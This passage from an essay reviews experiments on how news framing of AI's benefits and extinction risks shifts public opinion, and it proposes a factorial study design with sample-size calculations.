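| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

It makes sense for newcomers to change their estimates most, because more of the arguments are new to them. But they are also less able to spot a weak argument, and their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin's questions raised some counterarguments, though Soares was the only speaker arguing for a position. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates may have found the counterarguments convincing, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

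The audience had also chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. People who choose to attend may be unusually open to the argument, so the talk might persuade a typical audience less. It might also persuade a typical audience more, since that audience would start with lower estimates.

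Without a control group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the talk from other causes. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt they were expected to give a higher answer. A further 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the remaining answers exaggerate how persuasive the event was. Organisers with more applicants than seats could assign seats by lottery and survey the applicants who missed out on the same evening. That would provide a control group, though the applicants would still not be a cross-section of the public.

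The survey also did not ask about benefits. Attendees may have left with lower estimates of what AI could do for medicine, just as people lowered their estimates of nuclear power's benefits after reading about its dangers. Or Soares may have convinced them that AI will be extremely powerful, which could have raised their estimates of its benefits too. Kestin and Soares, who wrote up the results together, show that the event raised perceived risk in this audience, but not whether it made people better able to weigh that risk against AI's benefits.

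### Framed news about AI

Random assignment solves the control-group problem. In a US experiment in May 2024, researchers randomly assigned people to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs and education. The final groups had 829, 877 and 1,330 people.

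Readers of the benefits article rated AI's expected effects on daily life 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read only the definition, while readers of the risk article rated them 0.80 points lower. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and made people more doubtful that science solves more problems than it creates. The benefits article had no detectable effect on either. The risk article may have had more influence because people respond more to danger, or because its examples were stronger.

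The researchers also asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The benefits article moved answers 0.24 points towards the benefits, and the risk article moved them 0.67 points towards the risks. Because a single scale measured both, readers of the risk article may have seen more danger, less benefit or both.

The comparison group has another problem. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group read only the definition, so its impatient members stayed in the study. The comparison between the two articles is safer, because the same rule applied to both.

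*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot in human terms such as warmth, in machine terms such as precision, or in neither.

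Among readers of the plain description, those who saw the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale. But the published coefficients imply differences of only 0.03 points with the human description and −0.05 with the machine description, which makes the average across the three about 0.14. The 0.43 figure would therefore mislead a writer whose article described the chatbot in any detail.

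In the second experiment, 868 people read a progress or risk article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no detectable direct effect on trust in the chatbot. Readers of the progress version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, which the researchers interpret as a very small indirect effect of about 0.05 points. This interpretation assumes that fear itself changed trust, but the researchers randomised only the articles.

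Both German experiments compared an article about progress with one about risk and had no neutral article, so they can't show whether the progress version raised trust or the risk version lowered it. They also measured opinions of AI as a source of scientific information, which differ from opinions about cures and extinction.

Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude people who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. About three-quarters of participants in each experiment did this, so the researchers excluded only those who did it in five or more blocks. Identical answers would be a practical problem in almost any test of whether a message worked.

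### Crossing benefits with risks

Neither these experiments nor the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read about both benefits and risks. An older study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), included such a group in its survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Besides a definition of AI, participants read one sentence on its benefits, one on its dangers, both or neither. The sentence on dangers included the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The table shows their average support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

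| | Without the risk sentence | With the risk sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Without the benefit sentence | 2.50 | 2.41 |
| With the benefit sentence | 2.59 | 2.55 |

This is a factorial design, which combines every version of one factor with every version of another. The benefit sentence raised support by 0.09 points among people who didn't read about the risk (2.59 − 2.50) and by 0.14 among those who did (2.55 − 2.41), an average of about 0.12. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05. If reading about danger had crowded out the benefit, the benefit sentence should have raised support less among people who read about the risk, and the interaction would have been negative.

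Bingaman and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs and found a clear difference only between the benefit sentence alone and the risk sentence alone. But the average effect uses all four groups at once, which makes it more precise. The published averages and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.08 points, so the benefit sentence probably did raise support a little. The margin for the interaction is twice as wide, and the true value could lie anywhere from −0.11 to +0.21. (Participants also saw randomly assigned pictures, which this calculation ignores.)

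The experiment therefore does not settle whether crowding out occurs. It measured only support for AI, so it could not show whether estimates of benefit and risk changed. Its message was also a single sentence, which is much less than a reader gets from an article.

### A better test

A better test would keep the four groups and improve the texts and questions. The benefit text could explain how AI might bring cures for most cancers several years sooner, and the risk text could explain how people might lose control of an AI system that then kills everyone. The two texts should be equally long and specific. Each group should read a neutral text of the same length in place of any text it isn't given, so that all groups spend the same time reading. Half of the group that reads both should read about the benefit first.

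Researchers should check how people understand the texts before paying for thousands of participants. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes interviews and group discussions alongside surveys of 8,255 US adults about AI. Such interviews could show, for example, that readers think "lose control" refers to a company's share price or a faulty chatbot.

After reading, participants would rate the benefit and the risk separately, with a "don't know" option. They would estimate how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The researchers would calculate the correlation between the benefit and risk ratings within each group. They could separate the questions and reverse some of the scales to keep careless answers from inflating the correlation.

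To test whether readers are sensitive to size, researchers need to give different readers different numbers. Half the readers of the benefit text could read that AI might avert 5 million cancer deaths, and the other half 50 million. The researchers would then ask what added risk of extinction, at most, would be worth accepting in return. Someone who counts the deaths of living people equally should answer about 0.06% for the smaller number and 0.6% for the larger. People with other values may give very different answers, but the typical answer for the larger number should still be about ten times the typical answer for the smaller. If it is only twice as high, answers are rising much more slowly than the number of deaths averted, roughly in proportion to that number raised to the power of 0.3.

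The researchers could likewise put a 1% or a 10% chance of extinction in the risk text, then ask how many lives AI would have to save to justify that risk. Some people will reply that no benefit could justify it. The researchers should count those replies separately, because a refusal on principle is not evidence of numbing.

Participants would also report how torn they feel, because the ambivalence index calculated from their ratings measures only potential ambivalence. Feeling more torn is not necessarily a bad result. Someone who had never considered the risk may feel that way because they now understand the problem better.

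Finally, the researchers would contact everyone again a few weeks later, because early effects can fade quickly, as the advantage of tables over prose did in the trial by Brick and colleagues. They should first ask an open question about AI's future, to see whether people still think of benefits and risks unprompted, before repeating the ratings.

### How many people the test needs

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, this is 0.3 points. About 58% of readers would then score above the average for non-readers. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect if it exists.

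Each of the four groups has n people, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of the benefit text is the difference between the average answer of the 2n people who read it and that of the 2n who did not. Each average has a variance of σ²/(2n), so the difference has a variance of σ²/n. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is σ/√n.

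The interaction combines four averages, each from only n people. Their variances add up to 4σ² ÷ n, so the interaction's standard error is 2σ ÷ √n, twice that of a main effect.

With the usual 5% threshold for significance, 80% power requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. That is 1.96 to pass the threshold plus 0.84 to pass it four times out of five. Setting σ to 1 gives:

- Average effect of 0.2: n = (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 196 per group, or 784 people in total.
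- Interaction of 0.2: n = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 784 per group, or 3,136 people in total.

If the standard error doubles, a study needs four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. Bingaman and colleagues had between 469 and 504 people in each group, enough to detect an average effect of 0.2 but too few to detect an interaction of that size.

Even 784 people per group may not be enough. Suppose the benefit text raises estimates of benefit by 0.2 on its own, but by only 0.1 when people also read about the risk. The interaction is then 0.1, and detecting it would take 3,136 people per group. The interaction would be 0.2 only if the risk text eliminated the benefit text's effect. The average effect would then fall to 0.1, and detecting it would also take 784 people per group.

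If 30% of people don't return for the follow-up, the researchers need to start with 1,120 per group to finish with 784. They should also name their most important comparisons in advance, since adjusting for many tests would require still more people.

### Reading the results

The table sets out what the main patterns would suggest.

| Result | Likely explanation | What a writer could do |
|---|---|---|
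| Each text changes only the rating it discusses, and there is no interaction | Readers take in benefits and risks separately | Cover both in one article |
| The benefit text also lowers ratings of risk, and the risk text lowers ratings of benefit | An overall feeling affects both ratings, or readers are changing their minds about human control of AI | Avoid one-sided articles, and give separate evidence on each side |
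| The benefit text raises ratings of benefit less when the risk text is present | Reading about the danger crowds out the benefit | Return to the benefit after explaining the danger |
| A tenfold change in size barely changes the answers | Feeling has flattened, or readers can't place the numbers | Add a familiar comparison and test again |
| Both ratings and felt ambivalence rise, but one rating has fallen back weeks later | Readers may have dropped one side to stop feeling torn | Don't press readers for an immediate verdict |
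| Nothing changes | Readers already knew the facts, didn't believe them or didn't take them in | Check the answers to the factual questions |

Some of these patterns have innocent causes. Ratings near the top of a scale have little room to rise, so a second text can seem to have less effect only because the first already raised ratings close to the maximum. Researchers could reduce this problem by using scales on which few people choose the highest rating.

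For the second pattern, questions about human control would help distinguish between the explanations. If the risk text lowers ratings of benefit without changing expectations of control, the affect heuristic is the better explanation.

The correlation between people's ratings of benefit and risk needs similarly careful interpretation. Suppose it is −0.3 among people who read neither text and close to zero among those who read both. Readers may have begun to judge benefit and risk separately, or the longer reading may have made them careless. If the correlation also weakens among people who answered the factual questions correctly, carelessness is a less likely cause.

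Researchers should measure policy support separately from understanding, because two well-informed readers can still disagree about a pause in AI development. A balanced text may inform people better than an alarming one even if it produces less support for a pause.
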